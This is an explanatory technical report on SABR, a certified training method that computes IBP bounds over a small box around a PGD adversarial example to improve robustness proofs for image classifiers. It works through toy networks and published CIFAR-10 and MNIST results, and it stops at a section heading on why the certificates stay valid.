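# Certified training with small adversarial boxes (SABR)

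## What problem do small boxes address?

Certified training makes it easier to prove that a neural network will classify a given input, such as a photograph, correctly despite any change below a fixed size. Ordinary training rarely produces networks that allow such proofs, and networks trained to allow them make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) introduced SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) to reduce those mistakes. SABR computes its training loss on a small box of inputs around an adversarial example, whereas earlier certified training used every input an attacker could choose. Two older methods motivate the smaller box, because one underestimates how badly a network can fail and the other overestimates it.

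### Adversarial examples and the worst-case loss

An image classifier takes an image as a list x of pixel values and returns one score per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A change that no person would notice is often enough to make the network predict a wrong class, even when it classified the original image correctly. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In work on training, the term also covers the highest-loss input that an attack has found, even if the network classifies that input correctly. The rest of this report uses the term in this wider sense.

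Any guarantee needs a limit on what the attacker may do. The usual limit is the perturbation ball, the set of all inputs x′ in which each coordinate differs from the same coordinate of x by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The ball is shaped like a box because distance is measured in the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, most papers use ε = 2/255 or 8/255, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. At 2/255, the attacker may raise or lower each colour value independently by up to two steps out of 255. The ball only roughly captures which images look the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted it while calling for richer notions of visual similarity.

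Write yᵢ for the score of class i and t for the right class. The margin of a wrong class i is

mᵢ(x′) = yᵢ(x′) − yₜ(x′).

The network classifies x′ correctly when every margin is below 0. It is robust on the ball when this holds at every point of the ball, which means the largest value each margin reaches there must be below 0.

Training needs something smoother than right or wrong, and most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss,

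L(x′) = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp mᵢ(x′)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The loss is close to 0 when all margins are far below 0, and roughly equal to the largest margin when that margin is well above 0. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the average loss on the training inputs themselves. Mądry and colleagues put the worst-case loss in its place, which is the highest loss anywhere in the ball:

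minimize over θ the average over (x, t) of [ max of L(x′) over all x′ in the ball around x ].

The network is robust at any input where the inner maximum, the worst-case loss over the ball, is below ln 2 (about 0.69). The exponentials of the margins then add up to less than 1 at every point of the ball, so every margin is negative.

The inner maximum is intractable to compute exactly. The networks in this literature consist mostly of linear layers and ReLU units, which turn a number z into max(0, z). Each ReLU is either off and outputs 0, or on and passes its input through unchanged. The number of on/off combinations can double with every unit whose state the perturbation can flip, and deciding whether some margin reaches 0 in the ball is NP-complete. Training would need to solve this problem again for every input after every change to the weights, so it uses an estimate of the maximum instead.

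### Training on attacks

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, estimates the maximum by attacking the network. It starts at a random point of the ball and repeats the step

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign ∇L(x′) ).

Every coordinate moves a distance α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π then returns any coordinate that leaves the ball to the nearest value inside it. PGD training, the standard form of adversarial training, updates the weights to lower the loss at the point the attack finds. That point lies in the ball, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which PGD training is meant to minimize.

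Training on PGD's lower bound is a minor problem if the bound is close to the true worst-case loss, and Mądry and colleagues had evidence that it often is. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They granted that isolated points with far higher loss might exist, and such points have been found. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed a handwritten eight that the network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from ten random starts. An exhaustive search over the same allowed perturbations found a version that the network classified as a two.

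### Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, approaches the maximum from above. It pushes the whole ball through the network at once, keeping one lower and one upper bound on the value of each unit. A box has a centre c and a radius r, with one entry per unit, and at the input c = x and every entry of r is ε. Two rules carry it forward:

- Through a linear layer z ↦ Wz + b, the centre becomes Wc + b and the radius becomes |W|r, where |W| is W with the minus signs removed from its entries.
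- Through a ReLU, the lower end c − r and the upper end c + r are each clipped at 0, so that any negative end becomes 0. The new ends give the new centre and radius.

The absolute values appear because a weighted sum is largest when inputs with positive weights are at the top of their intervals and inputs with negative weights are at the bottom. At the output, the rules give an upper bound on every margin. Gowal and colleagues got better results by bounding the margin directly, as a linear function of the last hidden layer, than by bounding two scores separately and subtracting.

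Cross-entropy rises with every margin, so putting the upper bounds into the loss gives a number at least as high as the worst-case loss. The order is

loss at the PGD point ≤ worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss.

The IBP bound is sound, meaning no input in the ball can exceed it. Computing it takes roughly as much work as two ordinary passes through the network. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass over the training data for a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Standard training took 1.5 seconds, IBP training 3.5 seconds and PGD training with seven steps 8.5 seconds. IBP training is unstable at the start, however, and they found they had to begin with ε = 0 and raise it slowly.

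A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how far the upper bound can miss. Take x = 0 and ε = 1, so that x′ runs from −1 to 1. Both hidden units compute the same thing, h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x′ + 2). There is one wrong class, with margin

m = 3h₁ − 2h₂ − 4.

On this ball, x′ + 2 lies between 1 and 3, so the ReLUs change nothing and the margin simplifies to x′ − 2. Its true maximum is −1, at x′ = 1, so the network is robust.

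IBP bounds the hidden layer exactly. Each unit has centre 2 and radius 1, so its interval is [1, 3]. The margin then has centre 3·2 − 2·2 − 4 = −2 and radius 3·1 + 2·1 = 5, so its interval is [−7, 3]. Reaching the upper bound of +3 would require h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1 at the same time, which is impossible because the two units are always equal. IBP can't rule this case out because the box stores a separate interval for each unit and doesn't record how the units vary together.

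With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. PGD goes straight to x′ = 1, where m = −1 and the loss is 0.31, the exact worst-case loss in this example. The IBP bound of m = 3 gives a loss of 3.05. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is 0.27 at m = −1 and 0.95 at m = 3, so training on the IBP loss pushes the margin bound down about three and a half times as hard, even though the network was already robust on this input.

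That push favours networks on which interval arithmetic works well. For example, if the two hidden units have output weights of 1 and 0 instead of 3 and −2, the network computes the same margin, but IBP's upper bound is −1, which is exact.

### Verifiers and the two accuracies

Training can use a different bound from the one that later proves robustness. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network is robust. An incomplete verifier computes an upper bound on each margin. If all the bounds are negative, the network is proven robust; otherwise the result is inconclusive. IBP needs the least computation of any incomplete verifier, but its result is inconclusive on the first version of the two-unit network. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves robustness on the ball or finds a counterexample. It usually works by branch and bound: it picks an unstable ReLU,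 one whose input interval contains 0, treats "on" and "off" as separate problems, and bounds the margins again in each. Where the bounds still fail, it splits further. MN-BaB, a widely used complete verifier, also replaces IBP's boxes with more precise shapes. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that hard cases often remain unsolved with any reasonable amount of computation.

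Researchers judge the trained networks by two figures. Standard accuracy, also called clean or natural accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the network classifies every point in the surrounding ball correctly. Verifiers run under a time limit and a timeout counts as a failure, so certified accuracy can understate robustness. Accuracy under attack can overstate it because the attack may miss an adversarial example, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two.

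Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main methods on one seven-layer convolutional architecture with carefully tuned settings. Their CIFAR-10 figures for PGD and IBP, in per cent, are these:

| Training | ε | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
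| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |

Ordinary training of the same architecture reaches 91.27% standard accuracy. The zeros mean only that MN-BaB certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, not that attacks succeeded. At 2/255 the PGD-trained network may well be robust on most of the 72% of inputs that withstood attack, but nobody has shown it. For the IBP-trained networks the last two columns are nearly equal, so almost every input that withstands attack also has a proof. But their standard accuracy is lower than PGD's by 21 points at the smaller radius and 30 at the larger, and at 2/255 their accuracy under attack is lower too.

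### How loose boxes cost accuracy

Müller and colleagues trace much of this loss to approximation errors, which build up because each layer of a deep network starts from a box that is already too large and adds an error of its own. For example, in a network of three linear layers with no ReLUs, the smallest box around the true outputs has radius |W₃W₂W₁|ε, while IBP's box has radius |W₃||W₂||W₁|ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative terms can't cancel. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured this mismatch with a ratio of box sizes that they call propagation tightness, and proved that it grows exponentially with depth in linear networks with random initial weights.

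IBP works for training despite a mismatch on that scale because the weights adapt, making the interval bounds reasonably tight even though they are loose for networks in general. Gowal and colleagues compared two upper limits on the error rate of their IBP-trained networks, one from IBP alone and one from an exact solver that needs far more computation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the limits were 68.44% and 67.96%. The gap was wider at 2/255, where they were 55.88% and 49.98%.

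In the two-unit network, a change of weights removed the error without changing the function, but a larger network cannot always do this. Many useful functions depend on hidden units whose contributions partly cancel, and the IBP loss penalizes this dependence even where the network is robust. Regularization is pressure that keeps training from fitting the data as freely as it could. Some of it is useful, but IBP training applies too much, which Müller and colleagues call over-regularization. Keeping the boxes small constrains the weights so much that the network classifies clean images badly. Later methods have reduced this loss of accuracy but have not eliminated it. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) still describes verifiability as coming with a significant loss of standard accuracy.

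### Why not use tighter bounds?

If loose boxes cause the problem, tighter bounds seem like the obvious solution, and verifiers already use many. Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly, which are mathematically identical, bound each unit between two linear functions of the previous layer, whereas IBP uses two constants. The linear functions let these methods track how units vary together. On the two-unit network, they give the exact maximum, −1.

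Training with tighter bounds has usually given worse results. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations, which are rules for enclosing a layer's possible outputs in a simpler shape. At ε = 0.3, certified accuracy was 86.8% with IBP and 70.2% with CROWN. Across four datasets, no tighter relaxation consistently beat IBP, although one variant did slightly better on one FashionMNIST network (41.1% against 40.4%).

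The most instructive of the five is hBox, a relaxation that is strictly tighter than IBP. On any fixed network, hBox certifies every input that IBP certifies, so the network trained with IBP would have scored at least 86.8% under hBox too. Yet training with hBox itself reached only 83.7%, which means gradient descent failed to find better weights that existed. Jovanović and colleagues state as a theorem that a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse with a perfect optimizer, so the problem must lie in the search for good weights.

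They identify two obstacles to that search. The first is that CROWN's bounds are discontinuous. For a single unit ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1 and w a weight to be learned, CROWN chooses between two lower bounds, the constant 0 and the line x + w, based on which encloses the ReLU in the smaller area. The choice flips at w = 0, where the resulting lower bound drops from 0 to −1. A gradient computed on one side contains no information about the other. The second obstacle is sensitivity. CROWN's bounds depend on the first layer's weights through ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth, which creates many poor places for gradient descent to get stuck. IBP's bounds are continuous and piecewise linear in those weights.

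The explanation fits the results, but Jovanović and colleagues could not cleanly separate the effects. When they modified a relaxation to repair one property, another often got worse, and none of the modified versions beat IBP. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens narrow dips without changing the relaxation. Without smoothing, IBP reached 91.23% certified accuracy and DeepPoly 90.04%. With smoothing, DeepPoly reached 91.88% and IBP 90.46%. This reversal is good evidence for the hard-optimization account. The practical gain is modest, since the smoothed DeepPoly network beat the unsmoothed IBP one by only 0.65 points, and Kaulen and colleagues still describe IBP-based training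 as the source of the best results in 2026.

Other researchers tried combining bounds with attacks. COLT, from *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (2020), trains a network layer by layer while an attack searches the verifier's relaxation for points that make verification fail. IBP-R, from *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, runs attacks over a ball larger than the target one and adds an IBP-based penalty on unstable ReLUs. Both did well on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with certified accuracies of 60.5% and 62.0% and standard accuracies around 78%. At 8/255, their certified accuracy was lower than plain IBP's. On the same four-layer architecture, Mao and colleagues list 26.7% for COLT, 27.9% for IBP-R and 31.0% for IBP. SABR, also from 2022, applies IBP's rules unchanged to a smaller starting box.

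## How does training on a small adversarial box work?

Müller and colleagues present SABR as two short algorithms, one that picks the small box for a training image and one that trains the network on that box.

### Picking the box

The algorithm that picks the box takes an image x, its right class, the perturbation radius ε and the box ratio λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how wide the small box is compared with the ball. It then works as follows, treating each coordinate separately except in the attack:

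1. It intersects the ball with the valid pixel range. The lowest allowed value becomes l = max(x − ε, 0) and the highest u = min(x + ε, 1).
2. It sets the box radius to r = λ(u − l)/2. For any pixel at least ε away from both black and white, u − l is 2ε, so r = λε.
3. It draws a random starting point between l and u and runs PGD from there, keeping every coordinate between l and u.
4. It clips the attack point to the range from l + r to u − r. The result is the centre c of the small box.

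Clipping the centre keeps the whole box inside the ball. Suppose λ = 0.1, so the box's half-width r is 0.1ε, and measure one coordinate from its original value, so the ball runs from −ε to ε. If the attack ends at ε, a box centred there would extend to 1.1ε. Clipping moves the centre to 0.9ε, and the box covers [0.8ε, ε]. If the attack ends at 0.3ε, the centre doesn't move, and the box covers [0.2ε, 0.4ε]. Clipping never moves a coordinate by more than r, so the attack point stays in the box, possibly on its edge.

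Many coordinates end at the edge of the ball because the attack starts with large steps. Müller and colleagues move each coordinate by 0.5ε in each of the first four steps, by 0.05ε in each of the next three and by 0.005ε in the last. The ball is 2ε wide, so a coordinate whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge within four steps from any starting point. The smaller steps then adjust the coordinates that have not settled there.

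The formula r = λε fails near the ends of the pixel range. A black pixel has value 0 and can only get brighter, so its allowed interval, [0, ε], and its small box are both half the usual width. With λ = 0.1 and an attack that ends at ε, the box covers [0.9ε, ε]. This affects only pixels within two intensity levels of black or white on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, but it affects the entire black background of every digit on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

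CTRAIN, a software library for certified training, has an independent implementation called *sabr* that handles these pixels differently. Its attack has the same eight steps and step sizes by default, and it clips the attack point in the same way, but it always sets r = λε. For the black pixel above, its box covers [0.8ε, ε], twice the width in the original algorithm. When λ is above 0.5, a box of that radius is wider than the black pixel's interval, so CTRAIN covers the whole interval. Two programs can therefore run "SABR with λ = 0.7" on MNIST and train on noticeably different boxes.

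Even where r = λε holds, the box is tiny compared with the ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and at λ = 0.1 the box is a tenth as wide as the ball in each, so it fills 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the ball's volume. Covering the ball would take 10³⁰⁷² such boxes. Müller and colleagues note that earlier work propagated subsets of the allowed inputs for adversarial patches and geometric changes to the image. For those attacks, a manageable number of subsets could cover all the allowed inputs. For the ℓ∞ ball, the number grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so SABR uses one box and relies on the attack to find a useful place for it.

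### From the box to a weight update

Training then proceeds as in ordinary IBP training. The centre c and radius r pass through the network by the two IBP rules, which yield an upper bound m̄ᵢ on each wrong class's margin over the small box. These bounds go into the cross-entropy:

SABR loss = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp m̄ᵢ).

The algorithm adds an ℓ1 penalty to the loss to discourage overfitting. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a small constant. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the total with respect to the weights and updates them to reduce the total. The box stays fixed during this step. CTRAIN enforces this by switching off gradient tracking while it picks the box, so the update lowers the bound on the box already chosen and does not account for how new weights would have changed the attack. The next time the image is used, SABR attacks the updated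 network and chooses a new box.

The two-unit network from the previous section, with h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x′ + 2) and margin m = 3h₁ − 2h₂ − 4, shows what the smaller box does to the bound. The attack ends at x′ = 1, the edge of the ball. For a general λ, clipping moves the centre to 1 − λ, and the calculation runs:

- The box is [1 − 2λ, 1].
- Each hidden unit lies in [3 − 2λ, 3].
- The upper bound on the margin is 3·3 − 2·(3 − 2λ) − 4 = −1 + 4λ.

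At λ = 0.1 the bound is −0.6, compared with +3 for the full ball. IBP still pairs unequal values, h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2.8, but they now differ by 0.2 instead of 2. The loss falls from 3.05 to 0.44, much closer to the exact worst-case loss of 0.31. The bound is negative for any λ below 0.25.

The gradient changes even more than the loss. Suppose training moves the output weights from 3 and −2 to 3 − s and −2 + s, with s between 0 and 2. The network computes the same function for every s, since h₁ = h₂, but the bound becomes −1 + 2λ(2 − s). Increasing s therefore lowers the bound without making the network more robust. Starting from s = 0, the loss falls at a rate of 2λ times its derivative with respect to the margin. This rate is 1.9 on the full ball and 0.07 at λ = 0.1, about 27 times less. In this network at least, SABR almost stops pushing the weights away from harmless cancellation.

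### Between adversarial training and IBP

Setting λ = 0 shrinks the box to the attack point. IBP is exact on a single point, so the loss is the same as in PGD training. At λ = 1, the clipping range in step 4 shrinks to the midpoint between l and u. The box then fills the whole allowed region regardless of where the attack ended, and SABR becomes IBP training. Müller and colleagues describe SABR as a continuous interpolation between adversarial and certified training.

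For a fixed network and a fixed attack point, the SABR loss can only rise as λ grows. Each larger box contains the smaller ones, and IBP's upper bounds never fall when the input box expands. The box also always contains the attack point and never leaves the ball, which gives the order

loss at the PGD point ≤ SABR loss ≤ IBP loss.

The worst-case loss and the SABR loss both lie between the attack's underestimate and IBP's overestimate, but either may be the larger of the two. λ controls how far the SABR loss moves from the underestimate towards the overestimate. The best λ depends on the dataset and on ε.

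### The training recipe

Müller and colleagues took most of their settings from earlier work on IBP. Their network, CNN7, has five convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 512 units and an output layer. The weights start at values chosen to keep IBP's boxes from growing through the layers, and an extra penalty during the early epochs controls how many ReLUs are on, off or unstable. Shi, Wang and colleagues introduced this initialization and penalty for IBP training in 2021. SABR uses the small boxes to compute the penalty too.

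On CIFAR-10, training starts with one epoch (one pass over the training images) of standard training. Over the next 80 epochs, ε rises from 0 to its final value, and the small box grows in proportion because the ratio λ stays constant. At the end of this phase, with ε = 2/255 and λ = 0.1, the small box has a radius of 0.2/255, a fifth of the smallest difference between two colour values in the original image. Training then continues at full ε until epoch 160 for 2/255, or 180 for 8/255. The updates use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, on batches of 128 images. The learning rate starts at 0.0005 and drops to a fifth of its value twice in the last 40 epochs. The ℓ1 constant is 10⁻⁶ at the smaller radius and 0 at the larger.

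CNN7 applies batch normalization before every ReLU. This subtracts a mean from each unit's value, divides by a standard deviation, and rescales the result with learned constants. Once the mean and standard deviation are fixed, batch normalization is a linear layer and IBP's linear rule applies. The difficulty is choosing which inputs to compute them from. SABR computes the loss with statistics from the clean images, as earlier IBP training did. During the attack, it switches batch normalization to evaluation mode, which uses running averages from previous batches.

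The attack therefore targets a slightly different network from the one whose loss the update lowers. Mao and colleagues list this among several flaws in how published code handles batch normalization. They instead compute the statistics once per batch, from the clean images, and use them for both the attack and the loss. The shifting statistics had prevented them from training on a mixture of the ordinary loss on clean images and the SABR loss, and this change made it possible. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their best mixture gave the clean loss a weight of 0.3.

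Mao and colleagues say that they can't cleanly separate the effect of the repair from that of better tuning, because the repair opens up settings that were unavailable before. For plain IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, their code with the old settings raised certified accuracy only from 93.10% to 93.18%, and tuning raised it to 93.80%. With SABR on a smaller five-layer network, though, their code certified 92.62% and an earlier codebase certified 90.87% with the same settings. Such differences are as large as many claimed improvements between methods, so a comparison of SABR with another method is weak evidence if the two ran in different code. CTRAIN sets the batch statistics in yet another way, using a pass with the attack point, before clipping, according to a comment in its source code.

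### What the attack costs

Training on CIFAR-10 took Müller and colleagues a little over seven hours on one RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card made for gaming. MNIST took about three hours and twenty minutes, and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, took 57 hours. Proving robustness for the CIFAR-10 test images took longer than training on CIFAR-10, about 28 hours with MN-BaB on a similar card.

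SABR training takes longer than IBP training mostly because of the attack. Mao and colleagues estimate the time per batch in units of T, the time for an ordinary forward and backward pass. IBP takes 2T, while SABR with M attack steps from a single starting point takes (M + 2)T, or 10T for eight steps. They ran each attack from three starting points, so by their estimate a batch should take 26T on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, thirteen times as long as with IBP.

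The difference in measured training time is smaller. In the paper's runs at 2/255, SABR took about 6.7 hours, twice as long as IBP's 3.3 hours. At 8/255, SABR took 11.4 hours and IBP took 3.1. The measured difference is smaller partly because an attack step needs no gradients for the weights and so takes less time than a full training pass, but this can't explain the whole gap. SABR's training time is comparable to that of adversarial training with PGD, which took 7.8 hours at the smaller radius and 17.8 at the larger.

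### Shrinking unstable ReLUs

For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that it also helped to change IBP's rule for unstable ReLUs. If the upper end of such a ReLU's input interval is b, the modified rule gives the output interval [0, 0.8b] instead of the usual [0, b]. For example, the input interval [−1, 1] gives [0, 0.8] instead of [0, 1]. The original formula leaves other ReLUs unchanged, so one that is on throughout the box keeps its interval and one that is off throughout still outputs 0, although Mao and colleagues describe the change as applying to every ReLU.

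This is meant to slow the growth of the box more than a small λ alone does. Each unstable unit passes on a narrower interval, and the reductions compound over the layers. It would change nothing in the two-unit network, because both ReLUs are on throughout the ball.

Shrinking the interval excludes some possible outputs. In the example, the input 1 produces the output 1, which lies outside [0, 0.8]. The resulting margin bound may be too low even for the small box, and the SABR loss can drop below the loss at the attack point, which would break the order given earlier. The rule also makes the bound discontinuous. As the lower end of a unit's input interval rises through 0, the unit becomes stable and the upper end of its output interval jumps from 0.8b to b. Jovanović and colleagues attributed part of the difficulty of training on CROWN's bounds to discontinuities, so this jump is at least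 a concern, although nobody seems to have shown that it harms training.

It is also unclear how much shrinking helps. The network that Müller and colleagues trained with shrinking and λ = 0.1 certifies 62.84% of the full CIFAR-10 test set. A network trained without shrinking, at λ = 0.05, certifies 61.0% of the first 1,000 test images. The runs differ in shrinking, λ, and test images, so the 1.8-point difference can't be attributed to any one of them. Mao and colleagues kept the factor of 0.8 for this setting without tuning it, and used no shrinking elsewhere.

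### Why keep IBP inside the box?

SABR can use any method that bounds the margins over a box, not only IBP, and a tighter method would leave less error for training to counteract. Müller and colleagues tried CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP to find the input interval of each ReLU, then computes the final margin bounds with CROWN's linear functions. Balauca and colleagues point out that these bounds are not guaranteed to be tighter than IBP's on every network, although in practice they usually are.

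The comparison used CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with λ = 0.05 and the first 1,000 test images:

| Bounds inside the small box | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 80.3% | 56.7% |

Using CROWN-IBP instead of IBP reduced the number of certified images by 43 out of 1,000 and did not improve standard accuracy. Müller and colleagues attribute this to IBP's easier optimization problem, in line with the earlier findings on tight relaxations. The tighter bounds may instead have regularized the network too little at this λ, in which case a larger box would have suited them better. The nearly equal standard accuracies are evidence against this explanation, since weaker regularization normally raises standard accuracy. But the ablation includes only one CROWN-IBP run at one λ, which is too little to rule it out.

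On the full ball, it is less consistent which of the two bounds works better. When Mao and colleagues retrained networks with each bound and tuned them carefully, CROWN-IBP certified slightly more CIFAR-10 images than IBP at 2/255 (57.1% against 56.0%) but fewer at 8/255 (32.6% against 35.3%). The methods in their benchmark that came after SABR still all build on IBP.

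## Why is the loss not a sound upper bound, and what can still be guaranteed?

SABR's training loss is not a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss, because it covers only the small box and a worse input may lie elsewhere in the ball. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this when they introduce the method. Mao and colleagues call SABR's approximation "unsound but generally more precise", and Kaulen and colleagues call the loss an "unsound verified loss". The robustness proofs for SABR networks are still sound, because they come from a separate program.

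### How the losses are ordered

As stated earlier, the SABR loss lies between the loss at the attack point and the IBP loss, as long as the attack stays in the ball and IBP's rules are unchanged. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) proves this from the way the box grows with λ. The proof assumes without proof that the box for a larger λ contains the box for a smaller one. This follows from the paper's formulas for the ends of the box, though it isn't obvious, because clipping can move the centre as the radius grows.

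Take one coordinate whose allowed values run from l to u, and suppose the attack ended at a. The centre of the box is a, clipped to the range from l + r to u − r. Subtracting or adding the radius r gives the two ends:

- lower end = min( max(a − r, l), u − 2r )
- upper end = min( max(a + r, l + 2r), u )

As r grows, a − r and u − 2r fall while l stays fixed, so the lower end cannot rise. Likewise, the upper end cannot fall, so each box contains every box with a smaller λ. For example, if the ball runs from −1 to 1 and the attack ends at 0.3, the box at λ = 0.5 is [−0.2, 0.8]. At λ = 0.8, clipping moves the centre left to 0.2, but the resulting box, [−0.6, 1], still contains the smaller one.

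IBP's bound cannot fall when the input box expands. In a linear layer, the upper end of an output is computed by adding positive weights times upper ends and negative weights times lower ends. Expanding the input box cannot lower this sum, and similarly the output's lower end cannot rise. A ReLU clips both ends at 0, which never reverses these changes. By the same argument at each layer, expanding the box never lowers the margin bounds. Cross-entropy rises with every margin, so for a fixed network and a fixed attack point, the SABR loss never falls as λ grows.

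The order follows, because the box is the attack point itself at λ = 0 and the whole ball at λ = 1.

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it has this order and moves continuously from one end to the other, without decreasing, as a single parameter goes from 0 to 1. SABR meets this definition. The result does not apply to comparisons between networks trained with different values of λ, because their weights differ.

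The worst-case loss lies between the same two ends. To compare it with the SABR loss, consider the highest loss that any input in the small box really has:

SABR loss − worst-case loss = (SABR loss − highest loss in the box) − (worst-case loss − highest loss in the box).

The first bracket is the amount by which IBP overestimates the highest loss in the box. The second is the amount by which the highest loss in the ball exceeds the highest loss in the box. Neither can be negative, so their difference can have either sign. If the attack always found the highest-loss input, the second bracket would be 0 and SABR would give a sound upper bound at least as tight as IBP's, but no practical attack is guaranteed to find that input.

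### A network with two peaks

A small network shows how the SABR loss can come out too low. Take x = 0 and ε = 1, with one wrong class whose margin is

m = −1 + 2·ReLU(x′) + 5·ReLU(−x′ − 0.5).

The margin peaks at both ends of the ball, reaching 1.5 at x′ = −1 and 1 at x′ = 1, and it stays at −1 for x′ between −0.5 and 0. Its true maximum over the ball is therefore 1.5.

PGD follows the slope, so where it ends depends on where it starts. It moves right from any point above 0 and stops at x′ = 1. It moves left from any point below −0.5 and reaches the true maximum. The gradient is zero between −0.5 and 0, so PGD doesn't move if it starts there. A uniformly random start leads to the true maximum only a quarter of the time.

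Suppose the attack stops at x′ = 1. With λ = 0.1, the box is [0.8, 1]. The second hidden unit is off throughout this box and the first is at most 1, so the bound on the margin is −1 + 2 = 1. This bound is exact for the box but too low for the full ball. IBP on the full ball combines the maximum of the first unit, 1, with the maximum of the second, 0.5, as if both occurred at the same time, which gives −1 + 2 + 2.5 = 3.5.

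For a general λ, the box is [1 − 2λ, 1]. The second unit stays off until the left end falls below −0.5, which happens when λ exceeds 0.75. The bound is then 1 + 5(2λ − 1.5).

| λ | Box | Largest margin in the box | SABR's bound | SABR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.8, 1] | 1 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 0.75 | [−0.5, 1] | 1 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | [−0.6, 1] | 1 | 1.5 | 1.70 |
| 0.9 | [−0.8, 1] | 1 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
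| 1 | [−1, 1] | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.53 |

The SABR loss reaches the worst-case loss of 1.70 at λ = 0.8, even though the box still doesn't contain the worst input and no margin in it exceeds 1. The two losses match only because IBP's overestimate inside the box happens to equal the amount that the attack missed.

Adding a fixed safety margin to the loss would not solve the problem. If the weight 5 were 50, the left peak would rise to 24, but the SABR loss at λ = 0.1 would still be 1.31 whenever the attack went to the right. The gradient of this loss with respect to that weight is zero, so the update would not lower the left peak. Müller and colleagues also found bounds below the true worst case on a small MNIST network, where they could compute the exact value.

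Kaulen and colleagues run one attack per image and argue that using a new random start in each epoch approximates the worst-case loss well over the course of training. In the two-peak network, the attack would soon reach the left peak. Random starts are less reliable when few of them lead to the bad region, as with the handwritten eight from Gowal and colleagues.

### Shrinking invalidates the bound inside the box

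In the two-peak network, SABR's bound is at least correct for the small box. ReLU shrinking removes this guarantee too, because it multiplies the upper end of an unstable ReLU's output by 0.8.

Shrinking can make the SABR loss lower than the loss at the attack point. For example, if the margin on the same ball is m = ReLU(20x′ − 17) − 2.7 and the attack ends at x′ = 1, the ReLU outputs 3 there, so m = 0.3 and the network misclassifies the attack point. At λ = 0.1 the box is [0.8, 1] and the ReLU's input interval is [−1, 3]. Shrinking cuts the upper end of the ReLU's output interval from 3 to 2.4, so the bound on the margin is 2.4 − 2.7 = −0.3. The SABR loss is then 0.55, while the loss at the attack point is 0.85. A worst-case loss of 0.55 would prove the network robust because it is below ln 2 (about 0.69), but the box contains the misclassified point x′ = 1.

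With shrinking, the loss can also fall as λ grows. For λ below 0.075, the ReLU in this example is on throughout the box, so the shrinking rule doesn't apply and the loss is 0.85. At λ = 0.075, the ReLU becomes unstable and the loss drops to 0.55. The proof by De Palma and colleagues doesn't cover this variant because it assumes bounds that hold for every input in the box.

### Attacks that leave the ball

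The order also fails if the attack can leave the ball. Some of the SABR settings that Kaulen and colleagues selected in 2026 let the attack search a region more than twice as wide as the ball. They used CTRAIN, and ADA Research's documentation for it says the attack radius equals the ball's by default, so the attack can leave the ball only if the user changes that setting.

On the two-peak network, an attack with three times the radius can end at x′ = 3, where the margin is 5, higher than IBP's bound of 3.5 for the full ball. One of the two inequalities then fails. If the program keeps the small box around x′ = 3, the SABR loss is higher than the IBP loss. If it clips the box back into the ball, the box becomes [0.8, 1] and the SABR loss is lower than the loss at the attack point.

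De Palma and colleagues also used larger attacks with their own losses, which combine the attack's result with IBP's bound over the full ball. At ε = 2/255, they ran the attack with a radius of 4.2/255 as a substitute for SABR's shrinking. Their proofs that these losses are expressive require the attack point to lie in the ball, so they don't apply to these runs. The best resulting network still reached 63.78% certified accuracy, slightly above the original SABR result, so a training loss evidently doesn't need to respect the order to produce good networks.

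### Why the certificates stay valid

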